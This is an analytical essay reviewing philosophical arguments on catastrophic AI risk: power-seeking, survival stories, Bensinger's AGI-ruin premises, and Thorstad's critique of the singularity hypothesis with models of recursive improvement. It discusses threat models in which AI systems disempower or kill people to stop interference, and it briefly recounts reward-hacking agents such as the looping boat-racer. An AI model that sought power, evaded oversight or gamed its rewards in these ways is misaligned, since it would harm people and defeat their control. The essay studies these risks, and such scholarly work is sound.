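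2. Why would they get it? They might be far more capable than people, there might be a great many of them, or people might hand power over because the systems are useful.
3. Why would that be catastrophic? The systems would compete with people for resources, and might disempower people to stop them from interfering.
4. Why would anyone build such systems? Companies and governments are competing, some people don't take the risk seriously, and a system might appear safe until people deploy it.

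The second argument is for the singularity hypothesis. Bales and colleagues quote Chalmers's premises for it in full, alongside Bostrom's account of takeoff. They treat an intelligence explosion as "one reason" to expect machines capable enough to be dangerous, so it supports only one of the three answers to the second question. Even if an explosion were impossible, large numbers of human-level machines might take power, or people might give it to them.

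They also explain why well-meaning designers may fail. Developers train many systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but it is hard to write a reward that captures exactly that behaviour. One system, trained on a boat-racing game that gave points along the way, steered in circles collecting points and never tried to win. Another learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These failures were small, but neither involved a machine that improved itself.

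Bales and colleagues are not convinced by either side of the argument about the explosion. The difficulty of measuring intelligence leads them to ask whether the proportionality thesis even makes sense. Let I be the amount of intelligence available and C the capacity to design intelligent systems. In its simplest form the thesis is

C = a · I

where a is a positive constant. This only means something if one can multiply an amount of intelligence by a number. If levels of intelligence only come in an order, like the places in a race, nobody can state the thesis at all. Chalmers's more general inequality has the same problem, because it compares ratios.

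But they think the thesis is less outlandish than it may seem. A more intelligent machine might give human engineers ideas for improving some quite different system, perhaps after years of trial and error, instead of designing a better version of itself. This makes the thesis easier to believe, but it also slows the process that is supposed to produce superintelligence soon after AI+.

Other philosophers have also written about power-seeking. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joe Carlsmith, presents its reasoning as a version of a "core argument" behind much of the concern about AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) addresses the first of the four questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a claim about machines' motivations, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue their goals to a catastrophic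 degree. It finds significant obstacles to the arguments for this claim, and points out that few of their defenders discuss what they mean by "power". In one well-known theorem, for example, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could have plenty of that ability without disempowering anyone.

Both debates appeared on the programme of MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* at the Australian National University. In one talk, Kirk-Giannini called the power-seeking argument the most influential argument for catastrophic risk and credited it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others. In the next talk, Thorstad criticised Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of the singularity hypothesis.

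### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, work from a very short argument. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. They then list four ways in which one of the premises could turn out to be false:

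- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody manages to build such systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

An intelligence explosion is the first of three reasons given to doubt the first story. The second is that superintelligence may not be necessary, because millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be enough. The third is that AI has been improving quickly and predictably as developers spend more on computing power.

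Cappelen and colleagues also consider the next few thousand years, which makes speed matter much less. Even the two-thousand-year rise in the slowest version of Bostrom's equation would fit within that period. But an argument about so long a period gives people less reason to act now.

To estimate the risk, one multiplies the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an even chance:

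0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 percent

Now suppose that a critic refutes the explosion, and that this raises the chance of a technical plateau from 50 to 80 percent. The risk falls to

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent

That is a large reduction, but refuting the intelligence explosion eliminates the risk only if it also rules out every other way for AI to become powerful enough.

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published the article with commentaries, and Cappelen and colleagues replied to them in December 2025. The critics argued mostly about the later stories. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, pointed out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that mass unemployment from automation might lead governments to ban further research. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objected that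 the four stories may not cover every way to survive, since there might be many superhuman systems, with the friendly ones restraining the rest. Vredenburgh worried about harms that build up slowly and leave people alive but badly off.

The reply to Svarc shows where an explosion could still matter. Cappelen and colleagues write that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between opponents of roughly comparable power. People probably couldn't deter a machine vastly more powerful than they are, but they might be able to deter machines of about human ability. Refuting the explosion would therefore make Cappelen and colleagues' second premise somewhat less likely, as well as their first.

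### Chalmers asks for the argument

In 2023 Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Yudkowsky directed him to lists of relevant considerations, and Chalmers replied that he couldn't see a central chain of reasoning in them.

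Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He wrote that the actual reason people expect ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". People had changed their estimates in response to many pieces of evidence, and different people gave weight to different ones. He nevertheless offered five premises about "STEM-level" AGI, meaning a system that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do:

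1. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they understand their situation and don't value human survival.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value human survival.
3. Without such breakthroughs or worldwide coordination, developers will soon make them capable enough to understand their situation and kill everyone.
4. If the first three premises are true and neither kind of breakthrough is likely to come in time, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
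5. Neither kind of breakthrough is likely to come in time.

None of these premises requires an intelligence explosion. The third requires machines to become very capable within about five years, which could happen through self-improvement, but developers might also achieve it by spending more on training. Speed still matters to Bensinger, who says people would have a much better chance if they could work with such systems for decades before a catastrophe.

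He admits that he changed the argument to suit its audience. In an earlier essay he hardly mentioned machines' goals, and argued that any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state is likely to be dangerous, whatever is going on inside the machine. He made goals more prominent in the new version because he expected Chalmers's readers to differ from his own. A philosopher who refuted the claim that machines will have goals could therefore refute part of the version written for philosophers without answering the earlier essay.

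Another reader, Jonathan Erhardt, wrote out a longer version in the style of analytic philosophy. It describes an AI's goals as a utility function, which scores every outcome. It argues that a powerful AI will push the world towards high-scoring outcomes, and that most possible utility functions conflict with human values because resources are limited. Developers create AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its performance in training. Erhardt compares this with natural selection, which shaped us to have as many descendants as possible but left us wanting other things. If gradient descent is similarly unreliable, it will probably produce an AI whose utility function conflicts with human values.

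Writing Erhardt's version out in this way makes its weak step easy to find. Training might often miss the intended goals but still produce goals close to them, rather than picking at random from all possible goals. Erhardt would need to show that a near miss is also fatal. Yudkowsky had argued for something close to this when he claimed that no simple instruction can capture human values, but Erhardt's version doesn't include that claim. It also doesn't include an intelligence explosion, since it starts from a powerful AI without explaining how it became powerful.

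### Did philosophers choose the wrong argument?

| Work | What it takes as the argument | Is an explosion a premise? | How it uses Chalmers's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eden and colleagues | Technological progress keeps accelerating | No | Calls it notable work and cites it on copying brains |
| Dreyfus | Early success in AI promises success in the end | No | Cites it |
| Müller and Cannon | Superintelligence plus orthogonality | No, but it is the background to one | As a summary of the discussion, and on Kant and Hume |
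| Landgrebe and Smith | Machines can match human intelligence | No | Among the works they answer |
| Bales and colleagues | Power-seeking, with the explosion as a separate argument | Only in the second argument | Quotes its premises |
| Cappelen and colleagues | AI becomes extremely powerful and then destroys us | No, it supports one | On whether intelligence can be compared |

None of these authors presents Chalmers's argument as the case for existential risk, so the strong claim that it became the template is false. But philosophers who discuss the intelligence explosion itself usually start from Chalmers and Bostrom, whose arguments Bales and colleagues call the most influential among academic philosophers. Six works aren't enough to show what most philosophers believed, and some may have had Chalmers's argument in mind without writing it down.

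The philosophers who concentrated on the intelligence explosion had good reason to do so. They responded to the arguments that were written in a form they could assess, and AI risk researchers had encouraged them to see the explosion as important. The reference page on the singularity at LessWrong, a forum where many of those researchers write, sets out Chalmers's three premises, and MIRI described its aim in terms of an explosion. Chalmers was sympathetic and had read a good deal of this work, yet he still had to ask for the argument for AI risk in 2023, so it is hard to blame less interested philosophers for not finding it.

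But the defence works better for 2012 than for later years. Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's papers were already in print by then, though neither presented its argument as a list of premises. Bostrom's book followed in 2014, and a reader could extract the steps from it, as Müller and Cannon tried to do. Carlsmith's report set out a series of premises about danger in 2022, a year before Chalmers asked. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lays out each of its arguments in steps, and the first begins with people building systems that pursue goals.

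The opposite charge, that philosophers mistook the tidy argument for the real one, fits some authors better than others. It is fairest against Smith when he goes from claiming that human-level AI is impossible to telling everyone to relax. It is unfair to Bales and colleagues, who say that the intelligence explosion is only one route to dangerous capabilities. Critics who write only about the explosion aren't making a mistake, as long as they don't claim to have refuted the rest of the case. If the real reasons for concern are a large collection of evidence that each person weighs differently, as Bensinger says, critics can't fairly be accused of missing the real argument until somebody tells them which evidence matters most.

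## What is Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis?

Ten years after Chalmers complained that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, Thorstad did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He released it as a working paper in November 2022, and *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version in 2024. He observes that earlier critics mostly doubted that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines would match people any time soon. He asks instead whether machine intelligence would grow as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires. McDermott had come closest to this objection in 2012, though the working paper doesn't cite him.

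In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad explained how he chose his target. Around 2021 he wanted to answer the more extreme worries about AI, but people kept pointing him to forum posts and online chats. He wanted an argument that serious philosophers had defended at length. He chose the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had both written about it, although he thought it was already losing popularity.

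### The definition, and what Thorstad grants

Thorstad takes the form of his definition from Eden and colleagues' collection of essays. A singularity hypothesis is a claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In Thorstad's version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity comes when agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. He cites two defenders of the hypothesis, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at two or three orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 or 1,000).

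The middle part of the definition is less clear. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only if one measures the amount added, yet his summary of the hypothesis allows "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth." In the Into AI Safety interview, he said that accelerating growth typically means hyperbolic growth. This ambiguity makes a large difference to what a defender of the hypothesis has to prove.

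Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years. He also told Into AI Safety that Chalmers was right about replacing "intelligence" with some other measure. If machines' scores on a combination of a hundred IQ tests, exams and benchmarks accelerated far past ours, it would be little comfort to hear that the scores don't measure intelligence. His one reservation is that anyone who says machine intelligence has already grown millions of times over should explain what they mean by it.

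### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubting the singularity hypothesis is that it is an extraordinary claim, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is implausible before anyone offers specific evidence for it. Its defenders therefore need to do more than show that an intelligence explosion is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations.

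How probable the hypothesis seems after new evidence depends heavily on how probable it seemed before. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 1 percent chance, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their probability rises to about 9 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent would end up at about 71 percent with the same evidence.

Thorstad doesn't give a starting figure, but he thinks it should be low because growth this fast almost never lasts. This reasoning is persuasive for Bostrom's example, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. It is less persuasive for slower exponential growth, since the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about every two years for half a century.

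Thorstad also became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the 2022 version, he calls the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommends "very low credence" in the hypothesis. In the 2024 version, he calls the assumptions "undersupported" and recommends low credence. He says his reasons for doubt don't show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, but that they leave its defenders with a burden they haven't met. Yet he writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, while allowing that others may disagree. A lack of good arguments for a claim can't show that it is uncontroversially false unless the claim was very improbable to begin with.

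### Why improvement might slow down

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

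His main example is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because companies devoted far more people and money to them. Over about 21 doublings, this decline means that each doubling took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before.

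Thorstad argues that good ideas would become harder to find even if AI systems did the research, because the easiest ones are found first, whoever is looking. He agrees that AI researchers would do better than human ones in one respect, since human scientists struggle to master a growing body of knowledge and machines can store it easily. But even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

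Falling research productivity means that progress needs more and more research effort. Whether progress slows depends on how fast the supply of effort grows, and in an intelligence explosion, each new machine would add to that supply. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of explosive growth already include falling research productivity in their models.

His next reason is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. He takes the point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a computation can run s times faster and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole computation speeds up by

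1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

The total gain is about 5.3 times when s is 10 and about 9.2 times when s is 100, and it never passes 10 however large s becomes. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks in software, where some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and in hardware, where people have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. He finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

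This objection is strong against a takeoff that lasts days but weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit three centuries of research into thirty years. The formula also assumes that people keep using the same process. Engineers sometimes remove a bottleneck by finding a different way to do the job, although they would have to keep finding new ways for an explosion to continue.

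Thorstad then turns to physical limits. Packing more transistors onto a chip takes more energy and produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects that engineers used to ignore start to interfere. In the published version, Thorstad accepts that people may find ways around some limits but expects growth to slow while they look.

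Chalmers had already written that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of a resource such as energy, but he expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Neither philosopher estimates how much energy a superintelligence would need. Because Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, such a shortage could prevent superintelligence without contradicting his conclusion. The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad states it, makes no exception for defeaters, so the same shortage would count directly against it.

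### Thirty-three million times as many transistors

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad reports that in all five, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance rose only linearly.

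To see what this implies, suppose that performance P goes up by one point whenever computing power C doubles:

P = log₂ C

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is about a 33-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings, which is worth 25 points by this formula. Getting to 50 points would take another 33-million-fold increase, and getting from 50 to 100 would take about a 10¹⁵-fold increase. For performance to keep doubling at regular intervals, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially. Thorstad implies that hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

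If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware instead, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. Anyone who accepts it must explain what "intelligence" then means, and why a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person should have godlike powers when computers did not acquire them from a supposed 33-million-fold gain.

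The result depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and as Ord has observed, Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. That doesn't explain the other three cases, however. Thorstad invites critics of these measures to propose others that show steady exponential gains, and says nobody has yet proposed a plausible one.

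Thorstad considers scaling laws in a footnote. These laws describe how a deep learning model's error on new examples falls as a power of the data, computing power and adjustable parameters that developers add. He says that, on the leading estimates, the improvement is less than proportional to these inputs, so it doesn't support even Chalmers's exponential version. He also accepts that abilities can jump suddenly as models grow, but says nobody has turned this into an argument that a jump to superintelligence is likely.

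This evidence is about what more hardware achieves. Chalmers used fast hardware to explain why the steps from AI+ to AI++ would be quick, but he attributed the gains in intelligence to more intelligent designers finding better designs. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck to AI and hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive. Thorstad's figures show that making machines more intelligent by adding computing power alone would be very expensive.

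### Turing and the average human

The proportionality thesis still needs its own support. Chalmers cited Turing as evidence, whose supposedly small advantage in design ability over an average person enabled him to produce a computer. Thorstad calls this the observational argument and has two objections to it.

Thorstad objects that the Turing example covers only one moment in the history of computing, while the thesis is about the whole course of improvement. Sceptics can agree that returns were high at that moment. It was also a very favourable one, because Turing worked before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into bottlenecks. We can't tell from a single early observation whether returns will diminish. For instance, in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the first generation gains 10 percent, just as it would if gains never shrank.

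Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Turing's example therefore doesn't show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability. Chalmers could drop intelligence and speak only of design ability, as in his argument about the capacity G. But then the computer would have to be good at designing things, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since his achievements suggest that he was much better.

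Both objections seem right to me as far as the example goes, though Thorstad slightly overstates what Chalmers has to prove.

Thorstad writes that one observation is no evidence that high returns will continue indefinitely, but Chalmers restricts the thesis to a limited class of systems and suggests that a hundred steps might be enough. Even so, one step is very little evidence about the next hundred. In the 2022 version, Thorstad describes the Turing passage as Chalmers's whole argument against diminishing growth. Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and Thorstad shows that Chalmers gave little reason to think it more plausible than that.

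### Bostrom's evidence

Bostrom offered much more detail, and Thorstad tries to answer every specific suggestion in Bostrom's chapter on takeoff. He sorts the suggestions into plausible scenarios that Bostrom reads too much into, restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen, and mistakes about history.

| Bostrom's suggestion | Thorstad's category | Thorstad's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The first brain emulation could be improved quickly | Over-interpreted | The easy improvements come first, and Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns |
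| A machine could absorb the Library of Congress | Over-interpreted | Humanity already has this knowledge, and it has taken us only so far |
| Machines could run on more or faster hardware | Over-interpreted | Past hardware growth brought no astronomical gains, and many experts expect it to slow |
| One software insight could be enough | Restatement | This is possible, but Bostrom gives no evidence for it |
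| General reasoning could take over and improve itself | Restatement | The same |
| Capacity has doubled every 18 months under constant effort | Mistake about history | Intelligence did not double that often, and effort was not constant |

The objection about the library is the weakest of these. No one has read more than a tiny part of humanity's knowledge, so a machine that had read all of it might notice connections that nobody else could. Thorstad also considers each suggestion separately, but several one-time gains together might carry a machine well past the human level, even if none could sustain growth over several orders of magnitude.

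The historical mistake matters most, because Bostrom's hyperbolic example assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad replies that the eighteen-fold increase in research effort shows the recalcitrance of hardware rising. But this depends on the unit. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, and if transistors are the units, a late doubling adds vastly more of them than an early one. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors by about three million. The effort needed per doubling rose 18 times, so the effort needed per transistor fell by a factor of roughly

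3,000,000 / 18 ≈ 165,000

Measured this way, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. If a machine's design effort doubled each time its hardware did, each doubling would take about 57 percent as long as the one before, so an explosion would still occur.

If each doubling of hardware instead adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, as the evidence from chess and weather prediction suggests, the effort needed per unit of intelligence rises 18-fold over the same period. The growing difficulty of research is not enough by itself, so Thorstad's answer to Bostrom depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

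### Does Chalmers need accelerating growth?

Chalmers suggested that AI++ might mean a hundred times human intelligence, and he allowed decades for the step from AI+. If the growth takes thirty years and starts from about the human level, the yearly growth rate g satisfies

(1 + g)³⁰ = 100, so g ≈ 0.166

That is about 17 percent a year, with intelligence doubling every four and a half years. It is steady exponential growth, and the percentage rate never has to rise. Chalmers's conclusion doesn't even require that much, as three ways of reaching the same level show:

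| Years elapsed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 34 | 67 | 100 |
| Exponential | 1 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 100 |

All three paths produce AI++ within thirty years. The linear path doesn't accelerate on any measure, and its percentage growth rate falls from 330 percent in the first year to about 3 percent in the last, so Thorstad's definition excludes it. If "accelerating" means hyperbolic, as he said in the interview, the definition also excludes the exponential path.

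Thorstad gives a thousandfold increase in twenty years as an example of exponential growth that is too slow for an explosion, but it is easily fast enough by Chalmers's standards. The Global Priorities Institute summary is even stricter, describing the hypothesis as the claim that AI will far surpass people in "years or months at the most." Chalmers also thought "within years" would be reasonable, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

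So Thorstad attacks a stronger claim than Chalmers's conclusion requires. This weakens some of his reasons more than others. Growth of 17 percent a year is not obviously extraordinary for a technology, given that transistor counts grew by about 41 percent a year for fifty years. Bottlenecks that rule out an overnight rise may still allow one that takes thirty years. But his objections to the Turing example don't depend on speed, and good ideas may get harder to find whether growth is fast or slow.

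Thorstad's written definition mentions exponential growth, so he can reply that it covers growth of 17 percent a year for thirty years. He can also point out that a hundredfold increase was only Chalmers's example, and that the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human might be much larger. A thousandfold increase in thirty years would require growth of about 26 percent a year. Growth in transistor counts is also not the same as growth in intelligence. Nobody has observed any system's intelligence growing by 17 percent a year for decades beyond the human level, so a defender of the hypothesis still has to give a reason to expect it.

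Thorstad is less patient with people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI improves without accelerating and need not become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He told Into AI Safety that this is an entirely different claim, and that its defenders shouldn't be able to "opt out of saying what they said." That complaint doesn't apply to Chalmers, because his original 2010 article already set generous time limits and he has always required a superintelligence far beyond any human.

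Thorstad therefore gives good reasons to think that Chalmers hasn't established his third premise. Thorstad would need a further argument to show that the premise is probably false when the growth can take decades.

### Speed and numbers

Thorstad quotes Chalmers's passage about Turing but leaves out the next sentence, where Chalmers falls back on the claim that speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers appealed to numbers as well as speed. He gave the example of a system that could complete a Manhattan Project in a second, which he thought would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

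Thorstad doesn't discuss either passage. He comes closest when he answers Bostrom. He considers running artificial agents on faster or more numerous machines, and replies that intelligence grows slowly with hardware. He also says in a footnote that machines' advantages in memory and learning speed are compatible with falling research productivity. These advantages increase the amount of research that gets done, while his claim is about how much improvement a given amount of research produces.

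These replies don't fully answer Chalmers. The evidence from chess and weather prediction shows how slowly a program gets better at one task with more computing power, but not how much a thousand copies of an already capable engineer could achieve by working on a thousand different problems. The copies would get in each other's way on some projects, and they might all have the same blind spots, but a company can get more done by hiring more engineers even if the new ones are no more intelligent.

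Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a better reply. If a tenth of the Manhattan Project's five years went on construction and experiments that nobody could hurry, infinitely fast thinkers would still have needed six months, or two and a half years if half did. That makes Chalmers's figure of one second unrealistic, although six months would still have been astonishing.

Thorstad could also accept the fallback. Speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so a large population of very fast machines, each slightly smarter than the smartest human, could exist even if the singularity hypothesis were false.

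## Do the growth objections survive newer models and the AI progress of 2025 and 2026?

Critics of Thorstad's paper answered his point about diminishing returns by arguing that progress could still speed up if AI systems do the research and get better at it faster than it gets harder. Economists have since tried to measure whether this is happening, using data from companies where AI already does much of the work.

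### The exchange on the forum

In May 2024 the Global Priorities Institute posted Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Thorstad joined the comments. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI, had read only the summary but suspected that Thorstad had conflated a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. He pointed to work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth becomes hyperbolic even with strongly diminishing returns to innovation.

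Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can offset them by assuming stronger growth. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. Sevilla thought standard economic models of innovation supplied one, since they predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that his paper was "about the technological singularity, not the economic singularity". He was happy to leave the latter to economists, who he said generally regard it as a fringe view.

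Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, couldn't see the distinction, because economists think technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth. Harris defended it, arguing that AI that does most paid work might speed up the economy tenfold, but that showing it could overpower us would take a further argument. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed something in between, an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26 percent a year. He thought this could happen while people remained easily in control.

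Sevilla's models bear on Thorstad's argument because the same equations can describe AI research on its own, though Harris is right that a forecast about the economy isn't a forecast about superintelligence. Nicholas Kruus had also summarised the Global Priorities Institute paper on the forum, and a commenter there objected to a claim from Thorstad's blog that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, even if self-improving AI does all the research. The commenter replied that the AI's research output might grow faster than the difficulty, and added that the paper avoids this mistake.

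The forum users also disagreed about whether growth has accelerated through history, which matters for Thorstad's claim that an explosion would be extraordinary. Sevilla said that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading because the fastest sustained growth has been exponential, and history shows only moves from slower rates to faster ones. Ryan Greenblatt said that sounded very much like acceleration. Hanson's figures for past growth fit both descriptions, because his doubling times are steady within each era but much shorter in each new one. Anyone who accepts those figures should find another jump in economic growth less surprising, but the figures are not evidence about how intelligent a machine can become.

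Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, later co-wrote a philosophical defence called *Rebooting the Singularity*. It distinguishes a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak one is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also mathematically models the conditions for strong growth.

### How harder doublings can come faster

Most of these models descend from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

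growth rate = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

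A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β and ask whether it is above 1.

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2, and let the first doubling take six months. For the second doubling to take six months as well, research effort would have to rise by 78 percent, so improvements really are getting harder to find. But the first doubling has raised research effort by 100 percent. The second therefore takes about 7 percent less time than the first, and so on. Ten doublings take

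6 × (1 − 0.933¹⁰) / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 45 months

With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8. Each doubling now requires 138 percent more effort than the last to keep the same pace, but AI still supplies only 100 percent more, so each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort needed to keep the same pace | 78% | 138% |
| Extra effort that AI supplies | 100% | 100% |
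| Length of the first doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 45 months | 84 months |
| Time for twenty doublings | 67 months | 21 years |

The sentence on Thorstad's blog is therefore true in the right-hand column and false in the left. Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns counts against the claim in that sentence. Semiconductor research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chips went through about 21 doublings, so the equivalent of r is about 5. If better chips had directly produced more chip researchers, without anyone having to build factories, progress would have sped up enormously. To rule out acceleration, one has to show that research productivity falls fast enough to prevent it, not just that it falls.

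In the right-hand column, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take seven years even though growth slows throughout. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. A value of r below 1 would refute a singularity hypothesis that requires accelerating growth, but it would not show that his third premise is false. However, software efficiency is not the same as intelligence, and having a thousand times as many researchers is not equivalent to having one who is a thousand times as intelligent.

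### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β separately, but r is easier to estimate. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.51 times a year, while staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.36 times a year. This gives

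r = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by two groups connected with Epoch AI (Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill).

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
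| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1, and none lies wholly below it.

The data are poor. Estimates of how fast AI software improves differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli uses a range of about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, which gives an r from about 0.5 to 2.3 if staff growth is held the same. The periods don't match, since the staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the main efficiency figures cover April 2024 to November 2025. Staff counts also leave out the computing power used for experiments, which was growing quickly too. All the estimates describe a time when people did most of the research, so they may not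 apply to large numbers of AI copies, which could duplicate each other's work more than people do.

Tadepalli also thinks the simple model misses something important, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

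An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn more kinds of task. If AI becomes far more efficient but still can't do some essential tasks, the people who do those tasks limit the overall pace, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If AI learns more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to be divided among more work.

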